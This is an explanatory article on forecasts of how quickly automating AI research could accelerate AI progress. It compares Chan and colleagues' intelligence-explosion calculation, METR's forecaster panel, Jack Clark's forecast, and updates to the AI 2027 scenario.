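Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate from today's pace. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research but brings no initial jump in pace, and that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. With λ (the effect of extra researchers) at 1.40 and β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) at 1.01, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

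The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and it assumes r stays at about 1.4. It also depends on an unusually high λ, since economists usually expect a value below 1. If λ were 0.6 and r were still 1.4, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years.

Progress might also stop accelerating well before ability nears its limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible sequence in which AI first shortens each round of improvement, so the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a very fast but steady percentage rate, then slows as ability nears the limit.

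That ceiling could be far below the best possible intelligence. Neural networks might have lower limits than other designs, or developers might lack the data to train certain skills. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that surpasses people at everything, because current methods work poorly when there is no way to score the results.

### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they answer different questions. METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Apolo quotes a 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors. The third forecast in the table comes from the AI Futures Project.

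| Forecast | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR's panel, August 2025 | Will effective compute grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024? | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (medians) |
| Jack Clark, 2026 | Will an AI that could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, exist by the end of 2028? | 60% or more |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | When would a company choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI? | Likely in 2027, without a major deliberate slowdown |

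Only the panel's question is directly about speed. The answer is yes only if progress averages three times its earlier pace over a two-year period beginning by the end of 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's ability index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. If that index tracks effective compute, a threefold pace would be about 45 points a year, so even Anthropic has not reached it.

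The panel also made forecasts on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' rose only from 20 to 20.5 percent. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable. These medians are not robust, because the panel had only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

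Clark's forecast is about who does the research, and full automation would not necessarily triple the pace. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, Clark's company, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026, but the rest may be harder to automate.

A newer and larger survey suggests that experts' forecasts tend to be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a panel from late 2025 predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But that was only 5 of 15 problems, and better test scores do not by themselves mean that research is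 accelerating.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical. The faster forecasts rely heavily on the same METR report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

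### Is AI ahead of the AI 2027 scenario?

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known detailed forecast of a fast takeoff. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, and in their simulation, faster progress has roughly a 20 percent chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

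By the end of 2025, the scenario's dates looked too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the same group, made the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from a better model of how AI speeds up research, not from disappointing results. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on quantitative measures, including AI companies' revenue and valuations, was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

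In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the scenario, judged that reality was five months ahead of it. This time they compared how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Using METR's estimates, they estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speedup the scenario reaches five months later.

Both assessments could be right, since AI may speed up research more than expected while revenue or test scores lag. The research speed-up matters more for predicting a takeoff because it drives the feedback loop, but it is much less certain than a company's revenue. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, as METR's lower estimate implies, the five-month lead could disappear.
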